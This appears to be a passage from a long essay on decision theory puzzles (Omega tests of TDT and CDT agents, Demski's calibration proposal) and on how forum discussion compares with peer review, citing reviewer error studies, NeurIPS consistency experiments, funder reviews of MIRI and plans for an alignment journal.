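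The other test has ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent and put $1,000,000 in the box it was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie. The TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which wins 10% of the time. Picking at random makes all ten boxes equally likely, so the money is in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it.

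One reader said that the first problem singles out TDT agents almost as openly as a predictor that refuses to pay them. A TDT program might avoid the problem if it can tell itself apart from the simulated one. If two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a code comment that gives their names, and Omega simulated Alice, then Bob can tell that it isn't the simulation and can safely take both boxes. The user who posted the problems objected that programs that treat such small differences as important might stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and that Omega can always simulate Bob instead.

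Another reader argued that the problem isn't the same for every agent, because a CDT agent knows it isn't in the simulation and a TDT agent doesn't. That difference depends on the kind of agent, not on its decisions, so the reader considered the test unfair in spirit, although it passes Yudkowsky's definition. A follow-up removes the difference by having Omega toss a coin and simulate a CDT agent after heads and a TDT agent after tails. The TDT agent takes box B and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000, which is $1,000 more (two commenters miscalculated the gap as $500 and $5,000). If the TDT agent also took both boxes, each agent would get only $1,000.

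The most useful suggestion in the thread was to separate doing as well as you can from doing better than every other possible agent. A theory should do the first on every test, fair or not, and no theory can always do the second. A TDT agent meets this standard in these problems, since no other choice would have earned it more. But a follower of CDT can say the same about the original Newcomb's problem, where she thinks she took everything she could get. Answering her requires claiming that her choice and the prediction vary together in the relevant way, which is what the two theories disagree about. So the standard for a fair test isn't enough to decide between them.

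### Whether anyone could put the agent in the problem

In the 2026 essay "Coherent Care", Demski asks whether an agent's beliefs could match the problem people use to judge it. In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent smokes with or without the lesion, and it can know this about itself. If other people are like it, they all smoke too, so smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. If they aren't like it, the statistics about them don't apply to it. Either way, it would be false to tell the agent that its own smoking is evidence of cancer, and it seems harsh to mark an agent down for its answer to a false description.

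Demski traces the trouble to a habit of describing only the moment of choice, which he calls a decision-point, with a set of beliefs and a list of options. By this standard the smoking lesion is consistent, because the beliefs don't contradict each other. He proposes that a decision problem should instead be something like a computer program that takes an agent's way of choosing and returns a world and a payoff. The program can use what the agent would do in various situations, including ones that never happen, but it can't use the agent's code. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's beliefs match what happens when the program runs.

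There is more than one way to make this exact. Under "observation calibration", a predictor may ask what an agent would do on seeing a full box even if the box will be empty. Under the stricter "subjective-state calibration", even an imagined agent must have accurate beliefs, so an agent that knows the box looks full must still allow that the predictor may only be imagining the agent. Demski prefers the looser version because it covers more problems. If one also judges agents by their average payoff, UDT does better under the looser version because it pays in counterfactual mugging. But a UDT agent needs a prior, which its designer has to supply because these problems don't include one. CDT and EDT need only the beliefs the agent has when it chooses.

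Demski doesn't reject every miscalibrated problem. If an agent can never end up in some situation, that usually counts in the agent's favour, since nobody will see it make the mistake. He also discusses an objection from the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted decision theory to advise people who are somewhat irrational and don't know themselves well. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build such flaws in, but he accepts that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances. He would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent will learn.

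The proposal rules out fewer counterexamples than one might hope. The predictor in Bomb errs once in a trillion trillion cases, so an agent that would take Left can still find a bomb there and correctly believe it is there. Omega's simulation of a TDT agent also seems to qualify as a counterexample, because the program can contain a fixed copy of that agent without reading the player's code.

Demski finds the transparent version of Newcomb's problem well defined and the smoking lesion defective. One commenter had the opposite intuition, because people with the lesion might still resist their cravings, while a perfect predictor makes it impossible to take both boxes.

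Another commenter said that the essay's Newcomb example was wrong. In the example, the agent sees that the large box is empty, and Demski has UDT recommend leaving the small one anyway, on the grounds that agents who would do so find the large box full. The commenter pointed out that if Omega considers only what you would do on seeing a full box, your response to an empty one doesn't affect her decision, so you should take both. That is correct, and UDT recommends the same. A footnote in the essay allows for versions in which Omega considers the response to a full box, an empty box or both, and adds that the differences don't matter much on most theories. They matter here because leaving the small box makes sense only if Omega considers what you would do on seeing an empty one. The example works under that rule, and the argument about calibration doesn't depend on which rule Omega uses.

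## Forum discussion compared with peer review

A commenter corrected Demski's Newcomb example after the essay was public. A referee who noticed the mistake could have had it fixed before publication. Medical journals have planted mistakes in manuscripts to test how often referees notice them.

### How many errors referees find

In an experiment published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses each. The experiment also varied two conditions that differ between forums and many journals, namely whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports or stayed anonymous. The groups averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 weaknesses, with no statistically significant difference between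 them. However, hiding the authors' names seemed to roughly halve the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection.

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers, either in person or with a self-teaching package, made little difference. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

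Journals often use more than one referee. If three referees each had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to see than others and referees tend to find the same ones. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments.

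The counts may also understate what referees notice. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described an experiment, apparently Godlee's, in which no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who was one of the reviewers, answered that she had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely, but they never asked her to. Smith replied that some of the planted errors concerned interpretation, and that most reviewers still miss most errors.

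In Schroter and colleagues' trial, reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection. Greenhalgh is right that a referee needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, but this doesn't explain why reviewers who were willing to let the papers through missed so many errors.

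### Two committees for one paper

Referees also judge whether a paper is good enough to publish. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have twice measured how often these judgements agree. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two independent committees review the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed about 43 of them. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), most public discussion was about the finding that the committees agreed on only around half of the papers they accepted. Some people were surprised, although guesses made before the experiment had been roughly right.

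Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021. The organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two committees, which didn't know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reports went out, the authors withdrew 118. The committees decided on the rest as follows:

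| | Copy accepted | Copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Original rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23%, or about 27% if withdrawn papers are excluded). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts.

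Few of these disagreements seem to have been about a definite mistake. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee did, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for that reason, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. In most of the other cases, one committee presumably just thought better of the paper than the other did. When the organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors also disagreed, about a third of the time.

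### From medicine and machine learning to philosophy

None of these experiments involved philosophers, and the medical ones are a poor guide to peer review in decision theory. A medical referee has to judge a trial from a description of it, whereas a referee for Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on betting could redo every calculation. Referees in decision theory would probably catch more calculation errors, but they may be no better at noticing hidden assumptions, such as Demski's assumption that buying a certificate doesn't change what the agent will do.

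The NeurIPS results probably apply more widely, because philosophers also have to judge how good a paper is. Levy argues in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023) that a paper's quality depends partly on its context. Readers interpret a paper more charitably and see more in it when they know a good journal published it or when they trust its author. Levy thinks this is often reasonable, but suspects context matters somewhat less for formal and deductive arguments. If so, referees should agree more about a proof like Eisenstat's than about whether Bomb refutes FDT.

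Philosophy journals are also far more selective than NeurIPS. Levy says that many of them reject over 90% of submissions, while NeurIPS accepted 25.6% in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the NeurIPS results would have been more arbitrary if the conference had been more selective. Of the papers that two committees reviewed separately, one committee recommended 29 for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. These figures may overstate how arbitrary the top philosophy journals are, because NeurIPS chose those papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which is a more subjective criterion. NeurIPS also needed more than 8,000 reviewers at once, while a journal editor can look for two or three specialists.

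### Publishing first and reviewing later

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) argue that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would put their work online when they thought it was ready, and could update it in response to comments. Journals would then review what was already public and publish collections of the best work. Parts of mathematics and physics already work roughly like this.

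Heesen and Bright start with the drawbacks of peer review. While a paper waits for referees, other people can't build on it and may waste time duplicating it. Refereeing also takes time that the referees could use for their own research. Heesen and Bright then look for benefits that would justify these drawbacks and find little evidence of any. Reviewers often disagree about which papers are good, and they rarely detect fraud, since reading a paper doesn't involve repeating the experiment. Heesen and Bright compare the current system with their alternative criterion by criterion. They conclude that present evidence never favours the current system and sometimes favours the alternative, so they don't have to decide how much each criterion matters.

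Heesen and Bright admit to two difficulties with giving up peer review. First, journalists, officials and researchers in other fields use it as a guarantee that at least one fairly disinterested expert found a paper worth publishing, and would need some other sign without it. Second, readers might give even more of their attention to famous authors, because an unknown author could no longer win an audience by getting into a prestigious journal. Heesen and Bright think the evidence on both points is too limited to count against the idea, and ask for more research.

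*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) objects that Heesen and Bright ignore the cost of switching systems, overlook ways that review before publication helps to avoid bias, and don't consider the harm that might result from authors publishing more papers. The cost of switching is irrelevant to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which have always published first, but the volume of publication matters a great deal there. Heesen and Bright suggest that an editor could seek out reviewers for each new article to ensure a minimum number of readers, but an ordinary forum post has no such guarantee.

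### Who reads a forum post

Forums can be much faster than peer review. Eisenstat refuted Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths in a day. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months to go from submissions to decisions, which is quick by the standards of philosophy. But forums can also be slow to find errors. The claim that agents must maximise expected utility or be exploited circulated for sixteen years before Thornley examined the theorems behind it.

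Forum discussion can also go deeper than a referee's report. Demski and Gurkenglas argued about Troll Bridge over several replies, and each gave up part of their original position. An author and a referee usually exchange only one or two rounds of comments, through an editor. Some of the best scrutiny happened before posting, as when Diffractor read a draft of Demski's Dutch book argument and Demski then stated the missing assumption in the posted version.

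Not every forum post gets a thorough response. Nobody supplied the theorem about Dutch books that Demski asked for, and Demski's revised argument might have had few readers if another user hadn't reposted it. The thread in which gRR tried to construct a world that misleads an honest proof searcher ended when gRR stopped replying. If nobody objects to a post, its author can't tell whether experts agreed with it or never read it.

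*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), which describes an attempt to combine forum discussion with peer review, says the two find readers in different ways. A good journal makes somebody read a manuscript carefully when people might otherwise skim or ignore it, while a good forum attracts the most interested readers, whom an editor may not be able to identify.

Forum readers nearly always know whose post they are reading, at least by username, so they may defer to well-known authors. The same risk exists in journals whose reviewers see the authors' names. Drozdz and Ladomery (2024), in *The Peer Review Process*, report that papers are accepted significantly more often when reviewers know the authors' names and affiliations. *The present and future of peer review* cites early research that found reviewers biased towards well-known authorities and against new ideas. Deference may help explain why so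 many people repeated Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's claims about expected utility, but those claims were also easy to believe because they resemble real theorems. There is also evidence against deference on the same forums. Someone known only as Misha corrected Slepnev's logic, and Menotim narrowed a counterexample to FDT, though it is unknown how many readers noticed a famous author's mistake and said nothing.

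### Earlier literature, corrections and credit

Referees are supposed to know the existing literature, and Schwarz noticed that the FDT paper left out similar theories by Fisher and Gauthier. On a forum, whether anyone recognises earlier work depends on who happens to be reading. A commenter told Nesov that Korff had already come up with counterfactual mugging. Shah's construction, in which any behaviour maximises some utility function, had appeared in an earlier paper, and Shah learned of a flaw in the construction because one of that paper's authors joined the discussion.

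*Proceedings of ILIAD* lists academics' complaints about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. They include that it reinvents the wheel, neglects earlier literature and doesn't engage with the strongest criticism. Alignment researchers complain that academics are slow, care too much about credentials and won't give up on failed approaches. The organisers find substantial truth in many of these complaints, though they think the criticism is often misdirected.

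Peer review can also miss work that appeared on forums. Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper doesn't cite Demski or Armstrong, although Oesterheld credited both when announcing it on the Alignment Forum. The referees may not have known about the forum work.

Forum authors can correct a mistake within minutes, but many corrections stay in the comments. A commenter showed that the post on Troll Bridge applies Löb's theorem in a way that is invalid in general, but the post has no note about this. Dai reported the bug in UDT1 in a separate post, not on the original one. McAllister's impossible table entry has not been changed, and the correct entry is in a later comment.

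A published paper is harder to change than a forum post, so readers know which version the referees approved, but its errors also tend to stay in print. According to *The present and future of peer review*, 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals contained reporting errors, and inconsistent p-values affected the conclusions in one case out of eight. Journals now retract papers more often, but retraction is a clumsy way to fix a single faulty step.

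The two systems also reward critics differently. The date and username on a forum post show that Eisenstat found the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture, whereas an anonymous referee who finds an equally good one usually gets no public credit. But Levy points out that philosophers need journal articles to get jobs, tenure and grants. A comment that settles a question won't do much for its author's career, and later authors may forget to cite it. Soares and Fallenstein's paper on counterpossibles doesn't list Slepnev or Nesov, who had worked out the underlying agent and its chicken rule on the forum.

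### Armstrong and the seven journals

Stuart Armstrong tried both routes with the anthropic decision theory he had developed for problems like Psy-Kosh's. He later told LessWrong readers that he had sent the paper to one philosophy journal after another:

- *Philosophical Quarterly*
- *Philosophical Review*
- *Mind*
- *Synthese*
- *Erkenntnis*
- *The Journal of Philosophy*
- *Harvard Review of Philosophy*

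Some journals rejected Armstrong's paper at once. Others asked for changes, which he made, and then rejected it too, sometimes narrowly. He thought the referees either didn't consider the paper important enough or were committed to the usual approach of assigning a probability to being one observer rather than another. His paper is instead about what you should do. He acknowledged that he might have explained it badly, but the referees disagreed about which explanations were bad.

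Dai had a similar experience as an intern at an industrial research lab, after finding a fairly simple improvement to a widely used piece of cryptography. Dai spent a month or two writing it up with help from a former professor, but a leading conference rejected the paper with comments too short to help improve it. Dai thought none of the reviewers had understood the main idea, and decided it was better to post informal write-ups to a mailing list, where the people who replied were interested and understood the subject.

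Armstrong pointed out that he and many academics use both forums and peer review, and defended some of the barriers. He said that anthropic reasoning attracts a lot of cranks, and that people often post ideas that published papers have already refuted. Dai replied that experts can recognise cranks easily, so they don't need anonymous referees to tell them what to read. But Dai accepted that peer review can show outsiders whom to trust, which is also the first of Heesen and Bright's two difficulties. Another participant, who had had a better experience with journals, found that working out what referees want is hard but makes papers stronger.

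These journals do publish decision theory of this kind. *The Philosophical Quarterly* published Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose argument resembles one of Armstrong's, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares. Both papers address a question that philosophers were already asking. Armstrong came to think he had difficulty mainly because his paper did not. Most philosophers in the area worked on anthropic probability, and he called their question meaningless but didn't cite the work in decision theory that might have supported him. If he was right, the referees were enforcing a boundary between subjects. On a forum he didn't need their approval, but he also had less reason to answer the people who disagreed with him most.

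### Reviewers hired by a funder

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, had to decide how much to give MIRI. It found the institute's research unusually hard to evaluate, so it organised its own peer review. MIRI sent five recent results that it considered particularly good. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff. Two of the foundation's technical advisers reviewed each of the four results that had been written up. The foundation also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

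Most of the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers estimated that an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might produce about as much as the five results together in one to three years. One paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer, and another got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years.

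MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence about the research, and an ordinary referee, who has much less time, could hardly assess such work at all. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to answer the question, apart from talking at length with researchers, which it was already doing.

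A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. One of the main reasons was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Most of the foundation's advisers were still sceptical, so the judgement depended heavily on the reviewer, as it had at NeurIPS.

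Four of the five results concerned uncertainty about mathematics, and Fallenstein and Kumar's concerned how a computer system can reason about computations like its own. None was about decision theory itself. Open Philanthropy discussed decision theory with MIRI separately, in the conversation that Rob Bensinger copied to LessWrong, which ended without a verdict. A referee would probably have made Bensinger and Demski settle their disagreement about what the name "FDT" covers, but both answers can remain on a forum.

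### The ILIAD proceedings and a new journal

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the theory of AI alignment. After the first one, which drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024, the organisers published nine papers as a trial run for a journal. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that the process took over eight months, though the organisers thought it should take two at most. Each author had to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers were satisfied with the overall quality of the papers, but this first attempt was as slow as a journal and lacked a journal's main advantage, an editor who chooses suitable reviewers.

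For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers planned to post submissions publicly during review and let anyone send the editors a review. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The payments came to roughly $850 a paper. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the abstracts, though the organisers had worried they would quarrel. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' responses.

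In 2026, some of the people involved announced a permanent journal called *Alignment*. According to *An Alignment Journal*, the journal will begin with foundational research, including the theory of agents, and will favour work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted at a machine-learning conference. Its founders criticise forums for not certifying quality and for letting trends and hype decide what people read. In a later post, they added that forum feedback is very uneven and that experts tend to read only the most popular work closely.

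The journal plans to combine features of forum discussion and peer review. It will announce submissions publicly, including on the Alignment Forum, and anyone will be able to volunteer as a reviewer, though an editor will decide whom to accept. Discussion between authors and reviewers will stay confidential so that people can be blunt. Once the journal accepts a paper, it will publish the reviewer abstract and normally the reviewers' names. Readers will therefore get some of the benefit of a comment thread without having to read a whole thread.

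Reviewers will probably earn between $500 and $2,000 per review. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. The reviewer would get another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early with an abstract, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. The founders acknowledge that payment could cause problems, such as editors preferring short papers because they are cheaper to review.

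When the founders announced the journal, they had an advisory board and money for the first year but were still looking for founding editors. They expected to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. They had not decided how much philosophy the journal would accept. One reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and the founders asked for examples of papers the journal should include. Another reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, which has circulated since 2010 without being published in a journal.

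### AI as author and referee

The founders of *Alignment* intend to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. They also want AI tools to flag errors that a program can check, suggest reviewers and compare reviews with the paper. One commercial service already produces a report on a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50, a small fraction of what the journal would pay a human reviewer. The founders don't expect bad AI-written submissions and reviews to overwhelm the journal at first, but think they could become a bigger problem as it grows. One reader proposed that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay reviewers for rejecting worthless work.

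AI makes text easier to produce, which strengthens the objection that Heesen and Bright's system would lead to too many papers. Forums have the same problem, because somebody still has to decide which new arguments deserve an expert's time.

Computers can do some of the checking. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was about one such system, HOL, so a machine could verify the answer to its question about agents that reason about themselves. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty use of Löb's theorem in the post on Troll Bridge, and could have shown gRR which of the eleven steps failed.

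A proof checker would have been less help with the disagreements that lasted. It could confirm Petersen's theorems about incomplete preferences, but the commenter who objected to them thought they avoided the problem through their choice of definitions. It could confirm Eisenstat's proof that PA proves action 1 would yield 0, but not that 10 is the better answer. Nobody could have entered Garrabrant's original conjecture into a proof checker, because he had deliberately left three of its terms undefined.
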